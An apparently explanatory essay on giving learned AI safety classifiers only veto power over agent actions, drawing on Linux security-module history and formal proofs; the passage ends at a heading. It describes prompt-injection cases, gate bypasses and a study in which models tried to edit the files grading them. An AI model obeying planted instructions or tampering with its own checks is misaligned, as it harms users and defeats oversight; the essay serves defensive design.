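# One-directional authority: learned safety components that may restrict but never permit

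## Learned filters and the rules they sit beside

An AI agent is a program in which a language model operates other software. Agents can now make purchases, run code and send email for their users (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Suppose a company asks an agent to email a report to Alice, a client. Before the task begins, the company writes a fixed rule. The message may go only to the address its directory lists for Alice, the attachment must be the version without the confidential fields, and the agent may send only once. The agent decides everything else, including the covering note. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules and works through a very similar delivery, in which the application supplies the rules and the agent only proposes actions for the rules to accept or refuse.

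Now the company adds a classifier, a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable messages. It reads each message before it leaves and can stop it. If the covering note to Alice contains an insult or a remark about another client's finances, the classifier can hold it back even though the address, attachment and count are all in order. But the classifier cannot send a message to Bob, because the fixed rule forbids his address however confident the classifier is that the message is acceptable.

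In this arrangement, a learned component may forbid things the rest of the system would allow, but it may never lift a prohibition. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, calls this a "Fail-Safe Union", in which several sources each give a verdict and each can only make the result stricter. The idea is older than language models. Access-control systems, which decide who may open which file, have long had a mode called "deny overrides", in which a single refusal overrides any number of permissions.

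### The parts of a guarded system

The main model does the work the user asked for, which here is writing to Alice. It operates under a base policy, the rules that decide what is allowed before any learned component is consulted. A policy's allowed set is all the actions or outputs it lets through. In the example, the base policy's allowed set contains one message to Alice, with any covering note, and no message to anyone else.

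Engineers usually build a base policy out of deterministic checks, which are fixed rules in code that give the same verdict on the same input. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines one for agents as a function that takes the name of the tool the agent wants to use, the arguments it supplies and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". The function changes nothing and doesn't call a language model, so nobody can persuade it to give a different answer.

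Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a base policy of this kind. Users write rules that deny an action, require a person's approval for it or allow it. The software checks the rules in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad rule that denies a family of commands overrides a narrower rule that allows one of them. The program enforces these rules rather than the model, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

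A learned component is a part of the system whose decisions come from a trained model. It holds a veto when it can block something the base policy allows but cannot allow something the base policy blocks. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a typical layout, in which a proxy intercepts every action the agent proposes. Fixed rules first reject forbidden tools and known dangerous patterns, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond. The remaining actions go to a small language model, trained on 273 labelled examples, which takes about 800 milliseconds to decide whether to block each one. The model cannot allow a call that the fixed rules have refused, because it never receives that call.

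The fallback is what the system does after a block. It might refuse, let the agent try again, ask a person or hand the task to a weaker model. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, the agent receives a short notice that the operation is not permitted. In Handschuh and colleagues' example of a payment desk, a suspicious transfer is held until a person reviews it. Designers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks down and gives no verdict. In the payment example, a model that does not answer counts as a vote to hold. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a gate that crashes lets the action run, so that a programming error does not stop legitimate work. Neither choice is obviously right in general, but with the second, a fault in the base policy can make the system allow more actions.

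Whether a component can only restrict depends on the base policy it is compared with. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes two ways for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to send mail from a user's Gmail account. By default, Claude asks the user before sending each message. In Auto mode, it can send a message without asking unless an automated check flags the message as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. If the base policy is to send every message, the check has only a veto. Compared with the default, however, the same check is a learned approver, because a message it doesn't flag can go out without waiting for a person. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

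### Four places for a learned component

Learned components are applied to the main model's inputs, its outputs, its actions, and its training or revision by developers. NVIDIA's software library NeMo Guardrails offers checks for the first three, and the company's *Guardrail Types* reports that input and output checks are the most common.

An email agent is vulnerable to the messages it reads. A stranger can send the user an email with a hidden command, for example in white letters on a white background, which a person does not notice but the model reads with the rest of the message. Text planted in a model's input to steer it is called prompt injection. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* counts this among the main dangers of handing an inbox to an agent. A filter on incoming mail tries to catch the planted text before the main model reads it.

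A filter on the writing side examines the finished draft. Engineers often use a guard model for this, a separate model that checks another model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Bengio and colleagues also describe monitors that work earlier, checking the intermediate reasoning some models produce before they answer and the activity inside the model.

Checks on what the model does apply when the agent proposes an action such as sending, deleting or paying. Sending an email can be harmful even if its text is harmless. A polite note with the company's accounts attached is dangerous because of where it goes, which a filter that reads only the note cannot detect.

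Training and revision happen away from any particular message. In a common method, people rate a model's outputs and its developers adjust the model toward the outputs that score well. A learned judge can take over some of this grading, or decide whether a proposed change to the system may go ahead. The catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues includes a cautious version of the second use, in which a language model reads a planned change to a set of rules and flags places where the effects seem to contradict the stated reasons. These flags open a review but do not change any rules, and the planned change cannot go through until a human reviewer has dealt with each flag.

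### Why engineers want them and why they distrust them

Fixed rules handle quantities, addresses and names well, but they handle meaning poorly. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a manager's agent asks an employee's agent whether Alex is free this week. The manager is entitled to ask, so a rule about who may query whom allows the question. The first reply explains that Alex has doctor's appointments on Tuesday and Wednesday and dinner with parents on Thursday. The reply is truthful, but it discloses medical appointments to an employer. A check that calls a language model rejects it, and the version finally sent gives only the free afternoon. A rule that bans the word "doctor" would pass "scan at the hospital" and block a message about a colleague's doctorate.

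The payment desk has the same difficulty. Its rules cover transfer limits and blocked accounts, but they cannot interpret a stated purpose such as "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back", which would alarm a clerk with some experience.

Even a rule with a simple aim can miss what it is meant to block because of how it is worded. A Claude Code rule against commands that begin with "git push", which publish code to a shared repository, does not match the equivalent command "git -C . push". Anthropic tells users that such a rule covers the form the agent usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. A deterministic check is therefore predictable, but it can make the same mistake every time. A classifier that has learned to recognize publishing code might catch both forms, and its operators can instruct it in ordinary prose. For Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic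 advises operators to describe their infrastructure as they would to a new engineer.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) make the strongest case for fixed rules in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, but grant that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content. They distinguish authorization security, which means that the system never carries out an action its policy forbids, from overall safety, which means that it does no harm, even through permitted actions. Deterministic checks can deliver authorization security if they are written correctly. A component that judges meaning can help with the harm that permitted actions cause.

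There are several reasons for this distrust, and the most obvious is ordinary error. A model that learned from examples will misjudge cases unlike those examples, and some that closely resemble them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) surveys technical safeguards of all kinds and concludes that they do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context. It gives the example of users who get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

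Deliberate deception is worse than error because attackers look for mistakes to exploit. David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls language models "inherently confusable". A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives a single run of text and predicts how it continues, with nothing to mark which sentences are the owner's orders and which are quotations from a stranger. The post therefore advises designers to rely more on safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do. It also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a phrase indefinitely.

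Bhattarai and Vu turn this into a general argument. A system that decides whether a passage is a command or data by looking only at its content is guessing at its meaning, and whoever controls the content can shape it to get the guess they want. They conclude that there will always be some text that gets past such a separator. The same holds for a guard model that reads the same text as the model it protects, so a message that deceives one may well deceive the other. The proof is only a sketch, and it leaves open how hard such text is to find, which matters a great deal in practice. It does support the narrower point that a low measured rate of successful attacks is not a guarantee, because the next attacker may try something that nobody tested.

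These considerations explain the appeal of the one-way rule. The learned component can interpret the covering note but might be deceived, so the rule allows it only to impose restrictions.

### False blocks, misses and the threshold

A learned component with a veto can err by blocking a harmless request or action (a false block) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses.

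Many classifiers return a score rather than a yes or no, and someone else has to decide how high a score is too high. The help page *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*, from an email service for agents, describes a scanner that gives each incoming message a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of an attack. The page calls the score "a judgment, not a guarantee" and leaves the response to the customer's own code. The customer picks a cut-off, called the decision threshold, and the system blocks every message that scores at or above it.

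Suppose 1,000 outgoing messages have passed the fixed rule, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. The figures below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, sent (misses) | Harmless, blocked (false blocks) | Harmless, sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 931 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 57 | 893 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 2 | 190 | 760 |

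At a threshold of 0.9, the false-negative rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, and the false-positive rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. At 0.2, the rates are 4% and 20%. Changing the threshold cannot improve both rates. Every message that scores at least 0.9 also scores at least 0.5, so lowering the threshold keeps all the old blocks and can only add new ones. Misses therefore cannot rise, and false blocks cannot fall. To reduce both at once, the company needs a classifier that separates harmful from harmless messages more cleanly, or it has to give the existing one more information.

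As the threshold falls in this example, the classifier also blocks more harmless messages for each additional harmful one it catches. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops ten more harmful messages and 38 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only eight more harmful messages and another 133 harmless ones. Because harmful messages are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can mean that most blocked messages are harmless. At 0.5, the classifier blocks just 6% of the harmless messages, but they account for 57 of its 97 blocks.

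No threshold gets a message to Bob. The classifier blocks nothing if the threshold is above 1, which leaves the company with its base policy, and it blocks all mail if the threshold is 0. Between those extremes, the company has to ask how much the asymmetry helps if an attacker can deceive the classifier and get a harmful note to Alice. It also has to ask how much harmless mail the classifier will block, and who will be worse off as a result. The rule treats a block as the safe outcome, which is wrong if the blocked message is the one warning Alice that her account is under attack.

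## What counts as tightening

The company's classifier can stop mail to Alice but can never release mail to Bob. Other learned components delete a sentence, hold a message for an hour or pass a request to another model, and it is harder to tell whether these actions count as restrictions. To decide, we need a definition that does not depend on the email example.

Let A(P) be the allowed set of a policy P. A policy P′ tightens P when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows nothing that P forbids. The two sets may be equal, so adding a classifier that never blocks anything still counts as tightening. Any change that isn't a tightening allows at least one action that P forbade, and is a loosening no matter how many other actions it removes.

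A veto fits the same notation. Let A(B) be the set of actions that the base policy B allows, and let A(V) be the set that the component V would leave unblocked if it saw every possible action. An action goes ahead only if it is in both sets, so the whole system allows A(B) ∩ A(V), which is a subset of A(B). This holds even if V is a classifier that is wrong every time.

### Three messages and two vetoes

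Suppose the agent could send only three messages, and the company adds a second, badly trained monitor beside its classifier.

| Message | Base policy | Classifier | Second monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite note to Alice | allows | no objection | blocks | not sent |
| Rude note to Alice | allows | blocks | no objection | not sent |
| Polite note to Bob | forbids | no objection | no objection | not sent |

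Before the second monitor is added, only the polite note to Alice survives, whichever component runs first. If the base policy runs first, it leaves two messages, and the classifier removes the rude one. If the classifier runs first, it leaves the two polite notes, and the base policy removes Bob's. The second monitor then blocks the note to Alice. It doesn't block the other two messages, but they stay removed. The company can now send nothing, which is inconvenient but allowed under the definition.

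When components can only veto, their order affects only how long the decision takes, which is why the proxy in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* runs its fast rules before its slow model. This assumes that every component evaluates the same action and that no component's verdict depends on what the others did. If components could also grant permission and the last verdict won, order would change the outcome. Bob would get his note if the classifier ran last, and Alice would get the rude one if the base policy ran last.

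Handschuh and colleagues call their version a union because it combines the prohibitions, which is equivalent to intersecting the permissions. Its verdicts, from least to most strict, are release, hold and block. One of their examples is an invoice-payment agent from a hackathon, which its developers tested on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should not have paid. The language model alone paid 178 of the 300, and the code checks alone paid 89. When either the model or the checks could hold a payment, the agent paid none of the 300, but it held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

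The definition guarantees only that the combination will pay no more bad invoices than the 89 that the code checks let through. The rest of the drop depended on the two sources making different mistakes, which varies with the data. In a blind run before the developers added further checks, the corresponding figures were 337, 174 and 29 out of 600.

### Safeguards that resemble the one-way rule

*Agenra* uses the reverse arrangement, which Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". Only the fixed rules can refuse, and the model picks from the allowed set without shrinking it. Under the one-way rule, a learned component can also refuse. The email example combines the two arrangements, since the main model proposes messages and the classifier can veto them.

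An advisory score removes nothing from the allowed set. The mail scanner described earlier gains a veto only when a customer sets a cut-off. If the customer instead shows the score to a clerk who may ignore it, the authority stays with the clerk.

Default denial means that the base policy forbids every action that nobody has expressly allowed. A component can hold a pure veto over such a policy or over one that allows everything by default. But a default-denial system also needs another part to add permissions, because a component with only a veto cannot add them.

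A system fails closed when it treats a crashed check as a refusal, and fails open when it treats the crash as approval. Either choice for a veto respects the one-way rule, because without the veto the system still allows only what the base policy allows. Handschuh and colleagues use failing closed at their payment desk and call it a "strict union". They also offer a "rule floor", in which the rules' verdict stands if the model call fails. They recommend it when holding everything during an outage would do more harm than the cases the rules alone would miss. Failing open is riskier in the base policy than in a veto.

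Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. It sets a target for how small the allowed set should be, while tightening only means making that set smaller. An agent with access to every account in a company is far from least privilege, even if ten classifiers can veto its actions.

### Restrictive and authoritative hooks in Linux

Linux developers argued over the same rule two decades ago, for security software with no learned parts. In March 2001, the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, a set of stricter access controls for the kernel, the core program that controls other software's access to the hardware. Several rival projects existed, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, asked for a general framework that could host any of them. Smalley, Fraser and Vance recount in *Linux Security Modules* that the company WireX started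 a project to build one, and that the work entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003.

Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) set out the design in a paper also called *Linux Security Modules*. The kernel already had discretionary access controls, the ordinary permissions by which a file's owner decides who may read or change it. The framework adds hooks, calls from the kernel to a security module that the administrator has loaded. For example, when a program tries to create a directory, the kernel first runs its own permission check and stops if the check fails. Otherwise it calls the module just before creating the directory, and the module either lets the operation continue or returns an error that ends it.

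A hook of this kind is restrictive. The kernel consults the module only when it is about to grant access, and the module may then refuse. *Linux Security Module Framework* (Wright, Cowan et al., 2002) says the module "can really only say 'no'". An authoritative hook would let the module override the kernel's decision in either direction.

The designers made one deliberate exception. Linux splits the administrator account's powers into separate capabilities, each of which grants something the ordinary checks would refuse. Torvalds wanted the framework to support capability logic as an optional module, so the developers included a permissive hook that lets a module overturn a refusal. They confined it to the more than 500 places where the kernel already ran a capability check. Because of this exception, Wright and colleagues describe their hooks as "primarily" restrictive.

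Their reasons concerned both security and the politics of getting code accepted. On 5 November 2001, Cowan (2001) told the project's mailing list in *Authoritative Hooks* that the project would not accept a patch adding such hooks before first submitting the framework to the kernel developers. Cowan's objections were that the patch was more invasive, made modules more likely to undermine the kernel's own logic by accident, and made the project more likely to introduce an error into the kernel itself. Cowan also feared that the patch would endanger the framework's initial acceptance. A conference slide, also titled *Authoritative hooks*, lists the motives as fear of new security holes and hope for easier inclusion.

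Restrictive hooks were also simpler to build. Many kernel functions stop as soon as they find a reason to refuse, so a module that could reverse refusals would need a hook at every place where a function might stop. The access checks were also mixed with other error handling, and Wright and colleagues thought that extracting them would almost certainly create security bugs. With restrictive hooks, they could leave the old checks alone. When another developer complained that the project should either keep an existing check or replace it with a hook, Smalley (2002) replied in *LSM changes for 2.5.38* that the hooks mostly added refusals, so the existing checks stayed. Replacing a check with a hook could have allowed anything that only the old check caught.

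Casey Schaufler, of the computer maker SGI, objected within half an hour of Cowan's message. In *Re: Authoritative Hooks*, Schaufler (2001) called the three concerns insignificant beside the "extreme limitations" of restrictive hooks, and accused the group of compromising the product to make the sale. SGI was working on auditing and on access control lists. An access control list can let a named user read a file that the ordinary permissions would deny them, which a module that can only refuse requests cannot do. Such a module also cannot keep a full audit record, because it never sees requests that the kernel refuses without consulting it. Other projects had to give up their hope of replacing the ordinary permissions altogether.

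Wright and colleagues said they might revisit the decision once the framework was well established. The restriction has lasted, and another argument for it appeared later. In *Authoritative hooks*, part of a comment thread on the news site LWN, Corbet (2022) recalled that Schaufler had once wanted authoritative hooks. Schaufler answered that they would have made it impossible to stack modules (run several at once). If one module with final authority returns yes and another returns no, the system cannot follow both. Ranking the modules settles the conflict but takes final authority away from the lower-ranked ones. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon's cloud permissions and Windows access lists avoid the conflict with deny overrides. Schaufler replied that restrictive hooks already work that way.

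A system could combine modules that grant as well as refuse, without their order mattering, by pooling all the grants and then subtracting all the refusals. But installing another module could then enlarge the allowed set, so an administrator would have to examine each module's grants before trusting the combined result. That check is unnecessary when modules can only refuse. The original framework left stacking to whichever module loaded first, which had to call the others and combine their answers. The current kernel, as Smalley and colleagues describe it, keeps a list of functions for each hook and calls them in a configured order.

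### Edits, warnings, delays and other hard cases

A component that can return "yes" still holds only a veto if access requires a yes from every component. While proposing hooks that could grant access, Nakryiko (2023), in *New BPF map and BTF security LSM hooks*, asked about an existing hook that seemed to grant an administrator's privilege when a program requested memory. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, replied that each module returns a verdict on whether the program may use the privilege, and the program gets it only if every module returns yes. The capability module is one of them, so another module, such as SELinux, cannot grant a privilege that the capability module withholds.

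Replacing one permission with another doesn't count as tightening. Suppose the company removes Alice from its list of permitted recipients and adds Carol. Neither list contains the other, so neither policy is tighter, and mathematicians call the two policies incomparable. Even a policy that drops a thousand recipients and adds only Carol isn't tighter, because it allows something new. A component that may only tighten can remove Alice, but somebody else has to add Carol. When engineers write policies in a formal language, a solver can search for added permissions automatically.

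Editing does not fit the formula A(B) ∩ A(V), because an editor sends a message the main model never wrote. Suppose the company's rules require a confidentiality notice on every report, and a filter that trims suspicious text removes the notice. The edited message is outside the allowed set, even though the filter only deleted words. Deletion can also reverse a message's meaning, as when "not" is cut from "do not pay before Friday". The company can keep the result inside the allowed set by running the fixed rules again on the edited text. Even then, the editor has more power than a veto, because it determines which allowed message Alice receives.

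Whether adding a warning counts as tightening depends on how finely the policy distinguishes messages. If the allowed set lists exact texts, a report with a warning is a different item from the report alone, and swapping one for the other gives a policy incomparable with the original. If the policy ignores warnings, the allowed set is unchanged and the warning is only advice. A fixed warning that engineers wrote in advance is safer than one the component writes itself, because an attacker who deceives the component may be able to choose the text the reader sees.

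Holding a message tightens a policy that lets the agent send at any time, because the delay removes only the earlier times, but it does not tighten a policy that requires the agent to send by noon. Circumstances can also change during the wait. If Alice leaves the client's staff at eleven, a message to her that passed the address rule at nine would break it at three. Wright and colleagues avoided a similar gap between checking and acting by placing their hooks just before the access itself, rather than where requests enter the kernel. The equivalent for a held message is to run the fixed rules again when someone releases it.

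Handing a request to a weaker model counts as tightening if the base policy depends only on the text of the reply and the weaker model's reply goes through the same checks. The fallback can then release only text that the base policy already allowed. If the company had approved only the stronger model for this work, or if the weaker model's replies skip a check, the fallback adds outputs that the base policy did not allow. Using a weaker model is not enough to make the fallback a restriction, because a less capable model can still write something forbidden.

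### The baseline

Suppose the company raises its classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 a month after deployment. On the invented figures used earlier, the number of messages sent rises from 903 to 951 out of 1,000, and ten of the 48 additional messages are harmful. This loosens last month's system, although the classifier still tightens the base policy, which would send all 1,000. If the company instead retrains the classifier, the new version will usually block some messages that the old one passed and pass some that the old one blocked. Neither system is then tighter than the other, though both send only messages that the base policy would send.

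The difference matters in practice if the classifier can adjust its own threshold. If tightening is measured against the base policy, the classifier may raise the threshold even above 1, where it vetoes nothing. It may only lower the threshold if tightening is measured against the current system, and mistaken blocks then accumulate until someone with the authority to loosen restrictions reverses them.

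The 2023 Linux proposal involved the same choice for BPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. To use BPF, a process needs certain capabilities, which also allow it to do much else. Nakryiko wanted to leave every process without them and have a security module grant exceptions to trusted programs. Moore and Schaufler instead wanted to give the process the capabilities and have the module take away any permissions the process did not need.

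Suppose a program needs operation x, but the capability that allows x also allows y and z. Both designs can end with the program allowed to do only x. The module has loosened the policy if the program started with no permissions, and tightened it if the program started with all three. The designs differ when the module fails to load, because the program can then do none of the three operations under Nakryiko's design and all of them under Moore's. Nakryiko objected to this, arguing that a fault in the module's policy might go unnoticed for a long time while the system was more exposed. Schaufler replied that a process should receive only the capabilities it needs, and that nobody in the discussion could solve the problem of misconfigured systems. Granting only the needed capabilities limits the exposure, but does not remove it when the smallest available capability is still too broad.

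Moore argued that the rule lets administrators rely on two things: an operation that requires a given capability on one Linux system requires it on every other, and switching on a security module never opens access that the system previously refused. Moore's test compares a machine with the security layer on to the same machine with it off. Anything impossible without the layer should stay impossible with it.

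A designer can pass such a test and still make the system more permissive by first widening the base policy and then adding a classifier to narrow it. Claude's Auto mode for Gmail, described earlier, has this structure. Mail that the user would have stopped can now go out if the automated check misses it. The designer therefore also has to compare the finished system with the one that existed before either change.

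## What the one-way rule guarantees, premise by premise

If a company gives its classifier only a veto, nothing runs that the base policy would have blocked, however wrong or compromised the classifier is. This follows from the intersection rule, since A(B) ∩ A(V) lies within A(B) whatever the learned component V permits.

The harder task is to make the rule hold in a real system and be useful to its operators, which takes four premises:

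1. Complete mediation: every action passes through the gate, the point where the system enforces the verdicts.
2. Separation: something outside the learned component combines the verdicts, and the component cannot write to the base policy or the gate.
3. Unchanged baseline: the base policy is no looser than it would be if the component did not exist.
4. Harmless refusal: blocking an action does no damage, either directly or through what happens next.

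Complete mediation and separation are enough to prove the subset claim. Engineers usually go further and conclude that a component that can only restrict is safe to add. That conclusion also requires that the baseline stay unchanged and that refusals be harmless.

### Three formal results

Bhattarai and Vu prove a version of the guarantee in which the untrusted component is the main model. In their Command Gate, designers fix a finite list of action types. The model proposes an action from the list, an authorization function returns "allow" or "deny", and a separate adapter turns allowed proposals into real tool calls. If the function is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the list or denied. In their example, a research agent reads a PDF containing hidden instructions to email the user's private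 key to a stranger. The model may well propose this, but the gate blocks it because the policy bars confidential material from emails unless an explicit step has released it.

The proof is short because the assumptions include complete mediation and separation almost word for word. Adding a learned veto after this gate leaves the theorem intact, but letting a learned judge decide what the gate allows would break the theorem's assumptions, however good the judge is.

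Real checks make mistakes, and Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, put a term for those mistakes into the bound. They consider an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Its operator fixes an authority ceiling, which is the set of effects the agent may have. It may edit ordinary source code, for instance, but not read passwords or alter the tests that grade it. Before each action, a verifier estimates the action's effects, and the gate admits the action only if they fall within the ceiling. Meanwhile the agent generalises from its refusals, writing itself a principle about what is forbidden and using it to choose later proposals. Qin and colleagues assume that these learned parts cannot write to the ceiling, the gate or the store of operator signatures. Over a run of n checks, they then prove that

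P(some action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The first term is the chance that the verifier underestimates an effect at least once. The second covers ways to bypass the gate's code, and the third covers an attacker who replaces the ceiling with a different policy that has the same cryptographic fingerprint. No term measures the quality of the learned principle. A bad principle can make the agent propose forbidden actions or avoid useful ones, but the same gate still filters its proposals.

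Qin and colleagues concede that a simpler form of containment is "true by definition", since whatever a gate admits is in its allowed set. Their theorem instead compares the ceiling with actions' real effects, so the difficulty lies in the verifier. The term δ_A(n) has to hold against any proposer, because a bad principle might steer the agent toward actions the verifier misjudges. It also grows with the length of the run. If each check independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong approval, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 1,000 checks is almost 10%.

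To measure the verifier's errors, Qin and colleagues attacked it 32 times, attempting four forbidden effects with eight disguises, such as misleading labels and file aliases. A blocklist of names let through 75% of the attempts, a search for forbidden strings 50%, and a verifier that resolved file paths in advance 25%. A verifier that also traced which file the program opened at run time let none through. Even if the 32 attempts had been a random sample of possible attacks, a verifier with a true error rate of 9% would block all 32 about one time in twenty. Verifying arbitrary shell commands or scripts is undecidable in general, and they do not claim to have a sound verifier for them.

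*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies what an attacker can learn rather than which actions run. Its theory is written in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Dongol compares two agents that follow the same plan under the same monitor. The first agent's model may obey instructions planted in what it reads, while the second agent's model never does. The first agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two values of the user's data apart by watching it, the attacker could also do so by watching the second.

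Suppose an agent looks up its user's account number, reads an email and displays a summary. The email contains a planted instruction to fetch a web address containing the account number. If the monitor withdraws the web-fetching tool when the agent reads the email, the fetch fails. Dongol's fence theorem generalises this example. The monitor must withdraw every tool that planted text could invoke no later than the first untrusted read, and must never restore it. Every plan is then relatively secure, however the model interprets the text, provided that each planted instruction produces a single call and that the model's timing does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. If the agent reads the email before looking up the account number, withdrawing the tools between those two steps is too late, because the model could already have sent out data left in memory from an earlier session.

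The theorem needs seven assumptions about the deployment, including complete mediation and refusals that the attacker cannot see. A monitor that denies every call is trivially secure in this relative sense, but tightening a monitor can destroy relative security. Suppose a plan deliberately sends a secret to the attacker with one tool, and planted text makes the agent send the same secret with another. The agent is relatively secure because the attacker would get the secret anyway. If the monitor withdraws the first tool, the comparison agent no longer reveals the secret, so the planted leak now counts against the first agent, even though the attacker knows no more than before. The subset bound survives any tightening, but it does not rule out leaks through permitted actions.

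### Routes around the gate

A gate can pass an action without checking what matters about it. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) found two such gaps in a gate that checked the recipients of risky actions against a list. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks, the email tool stored its addresses in fields called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". The gate looked for "recipient" and other singular names, so it never checked an email, and no error revealed the fault. Password changes have no recipient, so the gate passed those too, and all three attacks that succeeded in the banking tests were password changes. The subset bound held throughout, but the base policy it applied to was looser than its author believed.

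Combinations of actions create another gap. If the ceiling allows both reading a secret and sending a network request, a gate that judges actions one at a time will pass both. Qin and colleagues therefore treat the flow of secret data into an outgoing message as a separate effect, which the ceiling can forbid even when it allows both actions. Other routes bypass the gate. Dongol's examples include an agent with a browser that the monitor does not control, and stored memories that carry an old email's instructions into a new session.

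Separation fails most directly when the agent can edit the files that constrain it. Qin and colleagues gave two small open-weight models programming tasks and kept telling them that their fixes were failing. Without a gate, the models tried to alter the files used to grade them in 27% and 31% of runs, and each did so in all 12 runs of its hardest task. If such an agent can edit the settings file that holds a classifier's threshold, the classifier does not satisfy the separation premise.

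Indirect influence is easier to overlook. A company might let its classifier keep a list of trustworthy correspondents, and later have the address rule consult that list. The classifier still never approves a message itself, but it can now influence the address rule by adding Bob to the list. Some designs guard against this by letting software narrow permissions automatically but requiring approval to widen them. Yin describes Progent, a permission system for agents, as working this way.

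### A base policy loosened because the filter exists

Of these premises, designers are most likely to break the unchanged baseline, because they often build a filter so that they can allow more. After a few good months, the company might replace its rule about Alice's address with one that permits mail to any client in the directory, because it expects the classifier to catch misdirected mail. The classifier's formal powers stay the same, but a note containing Alice's accounts and misaddressed to Bob now reaches him whenever the classifier misses it.

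Let B₀ be the base policy the company would have kept without the classifier, and B₁ the looser policy it adopted because it had the classifier. The new system allows A(B₁) ∩ A(V), which stays within A(B₀) only if V blocks every action that B₁ allows and B₀ forbids. Under B₀, the classifier's misses on those actions were harmless because the fixed rule stopped the mail anyway. Under B₁, each miss lets a message through. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the earlier example missed 20% of harmful messages. At that rate, if the agent drafts 200 messages to the wrong client, the new system delivers 40 that the old rule would have stopped. Even that figure assumes the classifier does as well on misdirected mail as on the rude notes it learned from.

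The same problem arises when a developer releases a more dangerous model because a filter is ready. In the invented figures below, users make 1,000 harmful requests, the filter misses 4% of them, and the stronger model does 50 times as much damage per harmful answer as the weaker one.

| Release | Harmful answers | Damage per answer | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no filter | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
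| Weaker model with filter | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Stronger model, no filter | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Stronger model with filter | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |

The filter prevents 96% of the stronger model's damage, but total damage has still doubled if the alternative was to keep offering the weaker model without a filter. The filtered stronger model does less damage than the unfiltered weaker one only when m < d₀/d₁, where m is the filter's miss rate and d₀ and d₁ are the damage per answer from the weaker and stronger models. Here, d₀/d₁ is 2%. This comparison assumes that both models attract the same number of harmful requests, but a more capable model would probably attract more.

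Anthropic has openly made a decision of this kind. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and made general release of such capabilities conditional on new safeguards. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that restrict what ordinary users can do. A small set of vetted users can use the same underlying model with some of those classifiers lifted.

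Later events show how much depended on the classifiers. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report Anthropic's account that a US export-control order on 12 June came after Amazon researchers described a way to bypass the safeguards. The order led Anthropic to withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to its most advanced models, but that the company still trained a new classifier to block it. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. A reported bypass would hardly have had these consequences if everyone had already considered the model safe to release without the classifiers.

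Economists use the term risk compensation for the general pattern in which people who feel better protected take more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* models an AI lab that responds to safety work done by outsiders. The lab may cut its own safety effort, which economists would usually call crowding out, or it may take on more risk, so the net effect on safety is unclear. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* adds competition, so that a safety advance can lead companies to deploy riskier systems to outdo their rivals, which can erase the whole benefit. The advance does reduce risk when companies already operate at a level where further performance is prohibitively expensive, because they cannot then trade the added safety for performance. Both models are theoretical, so they show how compensation could happen but not how large it is.

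Loosening may still be justified if a stronger model behind a good filter does enough good to outweigh the added danger. But the subset argument doesn't support loosening, so the case for it has to rest on the filter's measured miss rate against determined attackers and on who bears the damage.

An operator can test the premise by asking what it would do if the component broke down for a week. If it would keep running under the base policy alone, that policy is probably the baseline it would have chosen anyway, but if it would suspend the service, it is relying on the component to make the base policy acceptable. In that case, failing open still satisfies the formal rule but is no longer tolerable, because an outage would leave the loosened policy in force without the component's restrictions. Smaller relaxations are harder to notice, such as dismissing a human reviewer or deleting an old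 fixed rule because the classifier seems to make it redundant.

### What happens after a refusal

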